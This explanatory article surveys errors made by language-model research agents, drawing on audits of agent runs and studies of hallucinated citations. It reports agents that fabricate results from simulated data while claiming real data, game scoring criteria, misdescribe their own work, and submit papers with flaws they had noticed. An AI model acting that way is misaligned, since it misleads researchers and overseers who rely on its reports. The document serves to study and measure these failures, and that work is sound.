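# Characteristic errors of language-model research agents

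## What research agents do and how their errors are measured

A research agent is a language model that carries out research with little or no human help, using software tools to search the literature, write and run code, analyse the output and draft a paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey, counts a system as an agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of the research. By this definition, a chatbot is not an agent when a person reads each answer and decides what to ask next.

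A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, files and a control loop. The model writes a command, such as a web query or a Python script, and the harness executes it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command, and the loop continues until the model ends the work or time runs out. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built mainly for programmers, also serve as harnesses for research agents.

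A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one research task. It produces a directory of run files: the code, the data the agent downloaded or generated, the log of commands and outputs, the result files, and the paper. Ideally these files also record the provenance of every number in the paper, meaning which code, data and experiment produced it. Many of the errors agents make are visible in the code but not in the paper, because the paper is fluent and its numbers are plausible.

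### One run, stage by stage

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 runs. One is a useful example because most of the work in it was decent. Its research question was whether a lightweight, interpretable model meant for small local hardware could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a deep neural network.

A run starts with ideation, where the agent turns the question into a hypothesis and a plan. Fei and colleagues' prompt required a falsifiable hypothesis, an alternative framing that the agent had considered and rejected, and a result that would prove the hypothesis wrong. The forecasting agent reasonably planned to train both kinds of model on the same data and compare their errors. Other agents made mistakes at this stage. One set out to show that the combination of three technologies was still an emerging field, and wrote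 that it would abandon this view only if more than half of the papers in its collection already combined all three. This condition satisfied the prompt but could not have been met, since the agent's own count put the share at about 0.67%.

The best-known error in literature search is the hallucinated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. An agent can also cite a real work for a claim that the work does not support, or stop looking too soon. One agent needed a figure for the energy used to press argan oil, found none readily available, and substituted values for rapeseed and coconut.

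The forecasting agent did best at coding. It downloaded a real energy dataset and split it strictly in time order, so that the models were trained on earlier data and tested on later data. It also fitted the input scaling on the training data alone. Both precautions guard against data leakage, in which test data influence a method's training or tuning and so inflate its score. The agent then trained two generalised additive models, which predict by adding up one simple curve per input, and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The LSTM was the baseline, the existing method or simple alternative with which a new method is compared.

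The LSTM failed to learn, reaching an R² of 0.076, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The agent had noted that values above 0.6 are typical. The script still ran to the end and printed its numbers.

A fault of that kind is a silent error, which is a mistake in code or data handling that raises no error message and yields plausible output. One of the 800 runs, on weather forecasting, contains a clear example. The agent had to average squared forecast errors over a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. After an earlier version of its code crashed because two arrays had incompatible shapes, the agent fixed the sum but not the divisor, so the code divided by 121 instead of 240. That inflated the mean squared error by a factor of 240/121, or 1.98, and its square root by about 1.41, so the agent reported an error of 37.9 metres instead of about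 26.9. Comparisons between forecasting systems remained valid because each system's error grew by the same factor, but the one number the task had asked for was wrong.

Coding is also the stage where an agent can game the criterion, which means raising the score without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

In the analysis stage, the agent turns output into findings. The forecasting agent correctly computed that its smaller additive model had an error 22.4% below the LSTM's, but the LSTM was untrained, so the comparison was not evidence that the additive model was good. Agents at this stage also report bugs as discoveries. In a study of battery ageing, a tenfold unit error made one kind of degradation look undetectable, and the agent presented this as a "critical finding" against the published paper whose method had detected it. Another error at this stage is post-hoc selection,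 which means choosing which result to report after seeing how the candidates scored on the test data. This can make a lucky score look like a better method.

Several errors can arise when an agent writes up its results. Fabrication is reporting a result that no experiment in the run produced. Misattribution is assigning a genuine result to the wrong experiment, metric or setting. Overclaiming is stating a conclusion more strongly or more generally than the evidence allows. The forecasting agent fabricated nothing, but it opened its abstract with the 22.4%.

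The last step is self-review, in which the prompt told the agent to reread its report as a sceptical peer reviewer would. The forecasting agent did this rather well, writing that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". But it then submitted the paper with the abstract unchanged. It could have fixed the problem by retraining the LSTM, or by adding a single line of code to report a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value.

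Fei and colleagues found that in 82.5% of their runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the conclusion anyway. This was the most common failure they found. Their explanation is that the review is just more text from the same model, and that nothing in the harness requires the report to change in response.

### The early systems

Automated research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace it to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, a laboratory system that formed hypotheses about yeast genetics, tested them and interpreted the results. It recorded its hypotheses and where they came from in machine-readable form, so a sceptic could audit each claim. Most of the general-purpose agents that came later did not keep such records.

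The current line of research agents begins with *The AI Scientist* (2024), from the Japanese company Sakana AI. AI Scientist-v2 succeeded it, and the chip company AMD later developed Agent Laboratory with Johns Hopkins University. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests of AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory in 2025 by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues. The researchers added noise to a dataset, which limits the accuracy that any valid method can reach. AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, above that limit. Both systems seem to have sometimes made up a synthetic dataset, analyzed it, and stated in the final report that they had used the original.

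These results come from systems built on models that newer ones have since replaced, so they don't measure the error rates of agents in late 2026. The method is still useful. Shah's team planted an impossibility and looked for papers that reported it. He has since proposed that journals and conferences audit the logs and code behind AI-generated papers as well as the text.

An outsider cannot do that for most systems. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues reviewed, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a particular run. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices.) The code alone does not show what the agent did when it produced a given paper. In the two large audits of 2026, the auditors avoided this problem by running the agents themselves and keeping all the files.

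### AutoResearchEval: 800 runs and 45 failure patterns

In August 2026, Fei and colleagues published the first of these audits, AutoResearchEval, which takes its tasks from real papers. They began with 5,878 candidates, dropped those that needed a wet laboratory or unavailable data, and built 100 tasks in seven scientific domains. For most tasks, the agent received the established view and the question it left open. The original paper's method and conclusion were meant to stay hidden, but agents on the open-ended tasks had web access, and a few found the paper their task came from.

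Seventy tasks are open-ended and have no score the agent can use to track its progress. The other thirty have a numerical target, such as the best published result. Eight pairs of harness and model each attempted every task once, with a four-hour limit per attempt, for a total of 800 runs. Runs averaged 92 steps.

Experts read complete runs without a checklist, wrote down every failure they saw, and grouped the failures until further reading produced no new kinds. They ended up with 45 patterns, each classified by the stage or stages where it appears and by one of four root causes. A judge model, a language model that grades another model's work against written criteria, then went through all 800 runs and recorded 12,712 instances of these patterns.

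| Root cause | What goes wrong | Patterns | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding and faithfulness | The text does not match the code, data, logs or literature behind it | 12 | 31.0% |
| Cognitive depth and adaptability | Thin search and reasoning, flaws noticed but left in place, dead ends pursued | 13 | 27.6% |
| Scientific integrity and alignment | Shortcuts, gamed metrics, buried negative results, overclaiming | 13 | 33.5% |
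| Engineering robustness | Crashes, numerical faults, unit mistakes, broken or missing files | 7 | 7.9% |

The small engineering share is probably the most informative line in the table. Engineering has only seven of the 45 patterns, and its share would be somewhat larger if the experts had split engineering faults as finely as the others. Even so, these agents mostly get code to run, and their main problems are in what the code tests and how the paper interprets the results.

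Fei and colleagues argue that the three large groups have a common cause: the models lack what they call a metacognitive loop, which involves checking the product against the evidence, revising it when it fails, and checking whether the method used to produce it was sound. They attribute this deficit to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns appear in all eight pairs. The study's design supports this conclusion only weakly. Six of the eight pairs used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the data cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a better harness could close the gap.

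How good was the judge? It was Claude Opus 5, running as an agent with a shell. It had the log, the agent's final files, the scoring code where there was any and the hidden reference answers, and it could rerun cheap calculations. Three experts had labelled 50 of the runs by hand, and Fei and colleagues compared the judge's labels with theirs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

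Correcting for chance agreement matters because most of the 45 patterns are absent from any given run, so two annotators who mostly answer "absent" will usually agree even if neither has examined the run. On single patterns, the judge matched the experts on 92.1% of labels, with a kappa of 0.75, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. On root causes, kappa was 0.83. Agreement among the experts was 0.85 after five rounds of refining the definitions.

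These are good figures for a judge model. A language model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, scored 0.53 and 0.62. But about one in seven of the judge's positive labels on individual patterns had no match in the experts' labels, and the judge missed about one in five of the experts' labels. The experts had also used the same 50 runs to refine the definitions, which may have raised the scores a little. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each pattern, and they treat the depth category as less certain than the rest because it requires a judgement about the agent's reasoning, not just a comparison of files.

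### Into the Unknown: 15 open problems and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out research that a working scientist wants done. The team recruited ten scientists, nearly all with a current or past affiliation to a US Department of Energy national laboratory. For each of 15 papers, one of its authors proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, and stated the conditions it would have to meet to succeed. One problem is to determine how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a way to reconstruct functions from fewer measurements than existing methods need.

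Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and substantial computing power, and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it in the same workspace to check and improve its submission, for up to five rounds. The task description disclosed everything the grading would be based on, so agents did not have to guess what the graders wanted.

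The grading covers integrity, completeness and sufficiency. The integrity check tests whether the paper truthfully describes the work, regardless of the work's quality. A typical criterion is that numbers in the paper must trace to log entries. Completeness covers the required deliverables, such as training logs or a plan file timestamped before the evaluation. Sufficiency means meeting the scientist's own conditions for success. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and criteria, and the scientists then corrected them line by line, making 112 edits.

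Nine agents each wrote one paper on every problem, for a total of 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons for failing the check were a mismatch between the paper and its code, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and claims of work the agent had not done.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine contestants. It graded each paper four times, and a criterion counted as passed only if at least three gradings passed it. In a test on 52 papers, all four gradings reached the same integrity verdict 86.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues also gave the original authors three anonymous agent-written papers each and collected their criticisms. The judge agreed with all 41 expert judgements on whether a paper had met its goal. It also agreed with roughly 80% of the major weaknesses the experts thought a reviewer would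 raise, counting only those the criteria covered. Because this comparison starts from the experts' complaints, it measures whether the judge catches real faults, but not how often it raises false alarms. None of the three questions put to the experts was specifically about integrity.

### What the counts mean

The figure of 12,712 instances counts each pattern once per run, however often it occurs there, so the average run showed about 16 of the 45 patterns. This is different from the number of mistakes in the 800 runs. One underlying fault can also trigger several patterns. For example, the forecasting agent's untrained LSTM could count as a missing baseline, as counter-evidence left unaddressed, as overclaiming, and as a flaw that the agent noticed and did not correct.

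A bigger problem is that Fei and colleagues required the judge to list a minimum number of issues per run, nominally 28, with separate minimums for each stage, such as ten for coding and four for the literature search. When a report fell short, the software told the judge to find at least five more issues than last time. The documented exceptions cover runs ruined by a single fatal bug or a broken environment, but not runs with little wrong in them.

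The quota was sensible because a judge model that reads a very long log tends to comment on whatever came last. The judge could not simply pad its list, since each issue needed checkable support, such as a line number or an exact value, and the labelling step could assign an issue to no pattern at all. But because the quota sets a minimum, the count cannot fall very far, however good the agents become. The totals for the eight pairs run from 1,396 to 1,818 instances per hundred runs, and they may be this close partly because of the quota. The rates of single patterns, which range from 1 to 660 of the 800 runs, are more informative than the total.

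Into the Unknown has the opposite problem, because its main grading fails a paper that misses a single criterion. If a paper had to pass 30 independent criteria and had a 97% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. An agent that gets nearly everything right would therefore still fail on most of its papers. Real criteria are not independent, since a paper with an invented table will fail several at once. This leaves more papers clean than the calculation predicts. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the integrity criteria and had 11 clean papers out of 15.

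Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading, in which meeting 90% of the criteria is enough. Comparing the two gradings indicates how much of the bad result is due to strictness. The comparison below converts their percentages into numbers of papers, out of 135.

| Condition | Passed every criterion | Passed at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 12 |

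The finding that most of these papers misdescribe the work behind them does not depend on strict grading. Under the looser rule, only ten more papers pass on integrity. The 104 that still fail miss more than a tenth of the criteria for a truthful paper. Six of the nine agents have no paper that passes under either rule. Those six meet between 54% and 67% of the integrity criteria, so no plausible change to the threshold would make them pass.

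The finding that no paper met every condition is less robust. A dozen papers came within 10% of the scientists' conditions for success. Also, 128 of the 135 papers had inadequate files or records, which is a failing when the task description asks for them but doesn't necessarily mean the science was bad.

Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", which is stronger than the criteria warrant. A paper fails if it fabricates an experiment. It also fails if the agent changed a setting in the code without updating the methods section, which misleads readers but is not fabrication.

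The two audits also define "integrity" differently. Into the Unknown fails a paper on integrity if the paper does not match its own code, while AutoResearchEval would count that fault under grounding and reserve "integrity" for shortcuts, buried results and overclaiming. The 33.5% and the 114 papers therefore measure different things and should not be compared as estimates of the same rate.

Neither audit graded papers by human researchers the same way. Human papers also have mismatched code and missing logs, and a judge required to list 28 issues would presumably find that many in a lot of them. The counts can therefore show which errors agents make and how those errors are distributed across stages and systems, but not how much worse, or in some respects better, agents are than human researchers.

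## References that do not exist or do not support the claim

A citation can go wrong in three main ways. The cited work may not exist. The work may exist, but the reference gives the wrong authors, year or journal. Or the reference may be accurate, but the work does not support the sentence that cites it. Researchers who study language models often use "hallucination" for both invented works and wrong details, and they seldom count unsupported claims, so a published error rate depends heavily on which of these errors the researchers counted.

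### Writing a reference from memory

A language model without a search tool cannot look up a paper. It writes a reference as it writes any other text, one word or word fragment at a time, choosing what is likely to come next given its training data. The reference for a famous paper appears many times in that data, so the likely continuation is usually correct. For an obscure paper, the most likely surname, title phrase and journal can come from different papers.

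*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited an article that does not exist. When Niimi asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique, the model gave a 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Two of the surnames, the opening of the title and the journal name come from real publications, and the model made up the rest.

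Niimi asked the same model for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. The model's references were more accurate for papers with more citations. Each tenfold increase in citations went with a gain of about 0.2 in similarity to the true record, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

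Among the partly wrong references, the model's accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with a paper's citation count, starting from fairly low counts. The model almost never got the co-authors or the journal right until a paper had around 1,000 citations. These errors are hard to spot because a reader is most likely to recognise the title and the first author.

Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citations. Niimi thinks the model guesses a year from when the topic was popular. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it asked for "recent" papers and its template showed 2023 as the sample year. In all four errors that Niimi prints in detail, the wrong year is 2023.

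Models sometimes miscite even famous papers. One of those four errors concerns a paper on generative adversarial networks with 19,612 citations. The model listed its authors correctly but gave it the title of a survey that none of them wrote. Several well-known papers on this subject have nearly identical titles, and the model seems to have merged them.

### When the model can search

Research agents usually have web search, which should solve much of this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how much it helps in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for an entry for each in BibTeX, a common reference format with separate fields for the author, title, year and so on. They then checked nine fields per entry.

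The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. A reader could probably still find the right paper from most of the flawed entries. The most common fault was a missing field, often the issue number or the DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication), and many of the wrong titles differed from the real ones only in formatting. The scoring labelled 1.8% of fields as fabricated and 1.0% as belonging to another paper. The 1.8% is probably too high, because a human annotator who rechecked 158 "fabricated" labels disagreed with 60 of them.

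Accuracy still depended on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022 but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though they had run a search for more than 97% of the recent papers. For page numbers, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 41.4%.

Rao and Callison-Burch say the errors occur because models often find the right paper but write its details from memory instead of copying them. This is plausible, but they could not observe it because the providers' search tools do not show where each field came from. Slow indexing must also account for some of the drop. GPT-5's knowledge ends in October 2024, so it had to search for papers from both 2025 and 2026, but it did much worse on AI papers from 2026. Search quality also seems to matter, since accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points between the famous and the recent papers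 for Gemini and by about 39 for Claude.

Copying a reference from a database record works better than composing it. In a second experiment, software fetched the official entry from bibliographic databases, and the model revised its own draft against it. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%, and the model introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields it had previously got right. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search the web and query the databases in a single pass, they introduced errors into 4.8%. The 78.3% somewhat overstates how well this would work in practice, because the published procedure starts the lookup from the paper's own web address or DOI, which an agent with the wrong paper in mind would not have.

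### Detecting each error

The usual test for an invented work is to search for its title in bibliographic databases and then, if nothing turns up, on the open web. A failed search is weak evidence that the work is invented, since databases have gaps and software often misreads titles. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) added a stronger test in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*. They opened the journal volume or conference proceedings at the cited pages. If an unrelated paper occupies those pages, the reference is wrong regardless of what the databases contain.

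A search that finds the cited title can also mislead. Bienz and colleagues could not find one title in any peer-reviewed publication, but it was on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper. The text had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone had uploaded it on the day submissions closed for the conference where the citing paper appeared.

Catching wrong details means comparing each field with the publisher's record, but that record is sometimes wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper due at a conference in February 2027, Denny, Barbre and colleagues examined references in computing-education papers. They checked by hand 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's database. In 229 of them, the reference in the PDF was correct and the publisher's copy was garbled.

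A database lookup cannot catch a real work cited for something it does not show, so a person or a model has to read the work and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, believe that this error is more common than invented works, but they did not measure it, and they say reliable methods for detecting it are still being developed. People have long made this error too. Denny and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis which found that computing-education papers did not always represent their sources' conclusions accurately.

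### An estimate from 111 million references

Most of the evidence on prevalence therefore concerns invented works. In the largest study of these, Zhao and colleagues extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed journal articles.

They first looked up each reference's title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic papers, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then removed unmatched entries that were not academic works, which left 2.33% of references unmatched. They extracted the titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which reduced this to 1.54%. They searched for the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a matching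 record or if several papers had cited a work with that title.

Some real works fail all of these tests, so Zhao and colleagues do not claim that any particular unmatched reference is an invention. Instead they use the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as a measure of ordinary error and attribute the later rise to language models:

excess references = total references × (current unmatched rate − baseline unmatched rate)

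If 1.4% of a million references are unmatched, and the baseline was 1.0%, then ordinary error accounts for 10,000 of the 14,000 unmatched references, and an estimated 4,000 are hallucinated. Nobody can tell which ones they are, so an unmatched reference drawn at random would have about a 29% chance (4,000/14,000) of being hallucinated.

The method depends on a constant baseline. If ordinary errors had risen from 1.0% to 1.1% for some other reason, such as more citations to works that databases had not yet indexed, the estimate in this example would fall by a quarter, to 3,000. Baseline drift probably does not explain the whole rise, because the unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022. The excess is also larger in arXiv subfields where more of the writing bears statistical signs of a language model (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of these signs.

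Other features of the method lower the estimate. It matches only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors. The Google Scholar step could also accept an invented work once several authors have cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations in other papers.

| Archive | Papers | References | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
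|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly number for PubMed Central must be an estimate for the whole collection, since 0.27% of the references in a typical month of the sample would be fewer than a thousand. Zhao and colleagues' headline figure is 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across the four archives. It assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year, so it is fair to round it to about 150,000.

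The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the surge depended on AI search tools and research assistants, which insert citations automatically, but they did not test this. If they are right, giving models web access made the problem in the literature worse, at least at first, even though it made each reference more likely to be correct.

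Most false references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few junk ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which half or more were unmatched grew by only 0.1. This is probably because authors accept a batch of suggestions from a model, most of them real, without checking every one. Spot checks will usually miss such references. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. Most of these references get past both preprint moderation and peer review.

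Zhao and colleagues found that the authors they could identify in hallucinated references had, on average, 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. This fits Niimi's account of how models compose false references, since a model that writes whichever name is most likely will tend to name people who publish a lot.

### Counts at individual conferences

Smaller studies have identified individual false references, so they can show what such references look like. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched all 17,842 papers from three computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers that cited at least one title it could not match, and they checked these by hand. They confirmed hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%).

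Nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms. Only about 5% of papers with a single flag had a hallucinated reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more, because parsing errors rarely occur several times in one reference list. Sakai and colleagues mostly limited the search to references that mentioned arXiv or a computational-linguistics venue, so the true number of papers with hallucinated references is probably higher. They also warn against assuming that anyone who cites a nonexistent paper used a language model, since the false entry may have come from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

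Denny and colleagues screened 113,588 references in computing-education papers published since 2021 and found 464 suspicious ones. They confirmed that 30 of these, in 14 papers from 2025 or 2026, were hallucinated. At the field's main conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Only 13 of the 30 were wholly invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, and every one listed at least some wrong authors. One gives the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but credits it to three prominent researchers who did not write it. Zhao and colleagues' title matching would accept all 17, so their estimate may miss a large share of what other researchers call hallucinated references.

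Bienz and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison with the years before ChatGPT. They checked every paper from the 2021 and 2025 editions of four high-performance-computing conferences. They found no untraceable references in the 2021 papers, but found 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none disclosed using it for citations.

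These counts use different definitions and filters, but in all of them between about 2% and 4% of papers at computing conferences in 2025 or 2026 are affected. The rise is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one team's software.

### How often agents do it

These papers almost all have human authors, some of whom used a model, so none of the counts is an error rate for autonomous agents. The rate in published papers depends on how many references the models suggested, how many of those were invented, and how many of the invented ones the authors caught. Suppose models supply 5% of references, 10% of these are invented, and authors catch half of the invented ones. Then 0.25% of published references will be invented, close to the figure for PubMed Central. The result is the same if models supply only 1% of references and half of them are invented. We therefore can't tell from the published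 rate whether a fairly reliable model is used widely or a very unreliable one is used occasionally.

Asking models directly for references gives much higher rates. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of references were hallucinated. Many of these experiments tested older models without search, so their rates don't describe current agents either.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested agents, though they checked web links instead of bibliographic references. They used reports that two "deep research" agents, one from Google and one from OpenAI, wrote in answer to 100 questions. These agents search the web in many steps and write a long report, but do not run experiments. Rao and colleagues counted a link as hallucinated if it failed to open and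 the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

By this measure, Google's agent hallucinated 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's agent 3.5%. Eight ordinary models that ran a single search hallucinated 4.8% of theirs overall. The two agents' combined rate was 10.7%, with Google's agent supplying 73% of the links. Rao and colleagues conclude from the combined rate that deep research agents hallucinate links more often than ordinary models, but OpenAI's agent did so less often than the ordinary models did on average.

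It is more useful to compare two uses of the same Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hallucinated 4.8% of its links with a single search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. The agent also cited far more pages, about 113 per report, so an average report contained around 15 hallucinated links. Rao and colleagues suspect that the model combines parts of the addresses of pages it has read into new, plausible ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They could not check either explanation without access to the systems' internals.

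A hallucinated link may still belong to a real reference, because the agent may have read the paper and garbled its address. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the figures could be too high, because a real page that has gone offline and that the Wayback Machine never saved also counts as hallucinated. Both agents date from 2025. An agent can test its own links with little effort. When Rao and colleagues gave three search-enabled models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%.

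Checking that a link works does not show whether the page supports the claim. An agent's run files can help an auditor in a way that a human author's bibliography cannot, because a full log of tool calls shows whether the agent opened a work before citing it. Fei and colleagues, for example, kept every tool call from their 800 runs. An agent may be right about a paper it never opened, but those citations are the ones to read first.

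## Invented results and numbers taken from the wrong experiment

Research agents make much the same errors with numbers as with references. Some numbers are invented (fabrication), and others are real results that the paper presents as something else (misattribution).

Fabrication often starts when an experiment fails or the agent never runs it, for example because a library won't install or training would take longer than the time left. The agent still has to fill in a results table, so it writes a script that generates plausible values or types some in. Misattribution can happen even when every experiment worked. A run can record thousands of values with similar names, from different seeds, metrics, data splits and models, and the agent puts the wrong one in the paper.

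### Why searching for the number is not enough

Suppose an agent trains a new model and a baseline three times each, with a different random seed each time, and saves three files.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| New model | Test error for seeds 1, 2 and 3: 0.118, 0.139, 0.142 |
| Baseline | Test error for seeds 1, 2 and 3: 0.137, 0.136, 0.141 |
| Summary | Mean test error: new model 0.133, baseline 0.138 |

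The agent then writes: "Averaged over three seeds, our model has a test error of 0.118, against 0.138 for the baseline."

Searching the files for both numbers would catch an invented value such as 0.097, which appears in no file, but it misses this error. The search finds the baseline's 0.138 in the summary and 0.118 in the new model's file. However, 0.118 is the result from the new model's best single seed, and the model's mean is 0.133. The real advantage over the baseline is 0.005, while the paper claims 0.020.

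The search can also reject a correct number. If the agent had calculated the mean while writing and never saved the summary file, the search would not have found the true value of 0.133.

With real run files, the search is even less useful, because a large directory contains almost any short number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) took 1,351 numbers from agents' papers and made each one wrong by shifting it seven units in its last decimal place. Nearly nine in ten of the altered numbers still matched something in the run files. The search also found matches for between 87% and 95% of the numbers that human annotators had judged unsupported. One of these, 0.1000, appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

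### When the experiment fails

The best-known figure on fabrication comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which reports that agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of cases, or eight of ten tasks.

Chen and colleagues hand-picked ten of the benchmark's 201 machine-learning research tasks to keep the work manageable. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), wrote the code and ran the experiments. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then reviewed the work with access to the code and execution logs. In eight of the ten tasks, the judges found that the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment.

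In one case that Chen and colleagues traced through the logs, the agent could not get its experiment to run and generated simulated results instead. A human reviewer had already noticed from the paper that the R² scores were unrealistic. Another reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. The judge models caught more cases than the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers and not the code. Chen and colleagues found that agents still fabricated results when explicitly told not to.

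The 80% figure is quite uncertain. Even if the ten tasks were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten would run from about 44% to 97%. The count also does not separate results that the agent presented as real from any it may have labelled as placeholders.

The two judges also disagreed about which agents did sound work. Gemini gave papers from Chen and colleagues' own agent an average soundness score of 2.0 out of ten and those from AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0, while Claude gave them 5.6 and 2.4, respectively. Relying on either judge alone would be risky.

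A second count gives some support to the first. The judges flagged suspected faked results in ten papers from each of these two agents, and human annotators examined the evidence for each flag. They confirmed faked results in more than half of each agent's papers, and in almost all of those from AI Scientist-v2. The annotators examined only what the judges had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but were unlikely to find cases the judges had missed.

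Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents often planned experiments they lacked the resources to run, and that nothing in the system checked for this beforehand. The agents spent between $1.15 and $2.40 on an average paper. All of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced, so the 80% figure does not establish a current rate.

Fabricated numbers can pass even a check that matches each number in the paper to its named entry in the results file, which is much stricter than searching for the value alone. This happens when a script saves simulated values to the file under the right names. An auditor would have to read the script to learn that no experiment produced them.

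### Which integrity criteria fail

For newer agents, the best evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which 114 of 135 agent-written papers failed the integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 of the judge's gradings, four per paper, to see which criteria the papers had failed. Combining the four gradings of each paper gave 2,376 verdicts on individual integrity criteria, of which 469 were failures.

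| What the criterion tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| The paper is accurate about what the agent executed | 26% |
| The baselines are honest | 8% |
| The agent did not report results selectively | 5% |
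| The code contains no hard-coded values | 1% |
| The agent did not use external code | 1% |
| The work is new and does not just repeat the published method | 0% |

In most of the common failures, the paper's description differs slightly from what the agent did. One agent reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when its logs showed 320. Another reported ten seeds after running nine, and a third described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied.

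Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical problem is a mismatch between the paper and the work, and that overt cheating is rare. The first claim is well supported. The low rates at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence for the second, because they include only what the judge noticed. Selective reporting, for example, is hard to detect in a paper that leaves out the unfavourable results. The judge also had only about 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers, so it checked a few headline figures rather than whole tables. The agents had a description of everything the grading would cover, which may have discouraged the most obvious violations.

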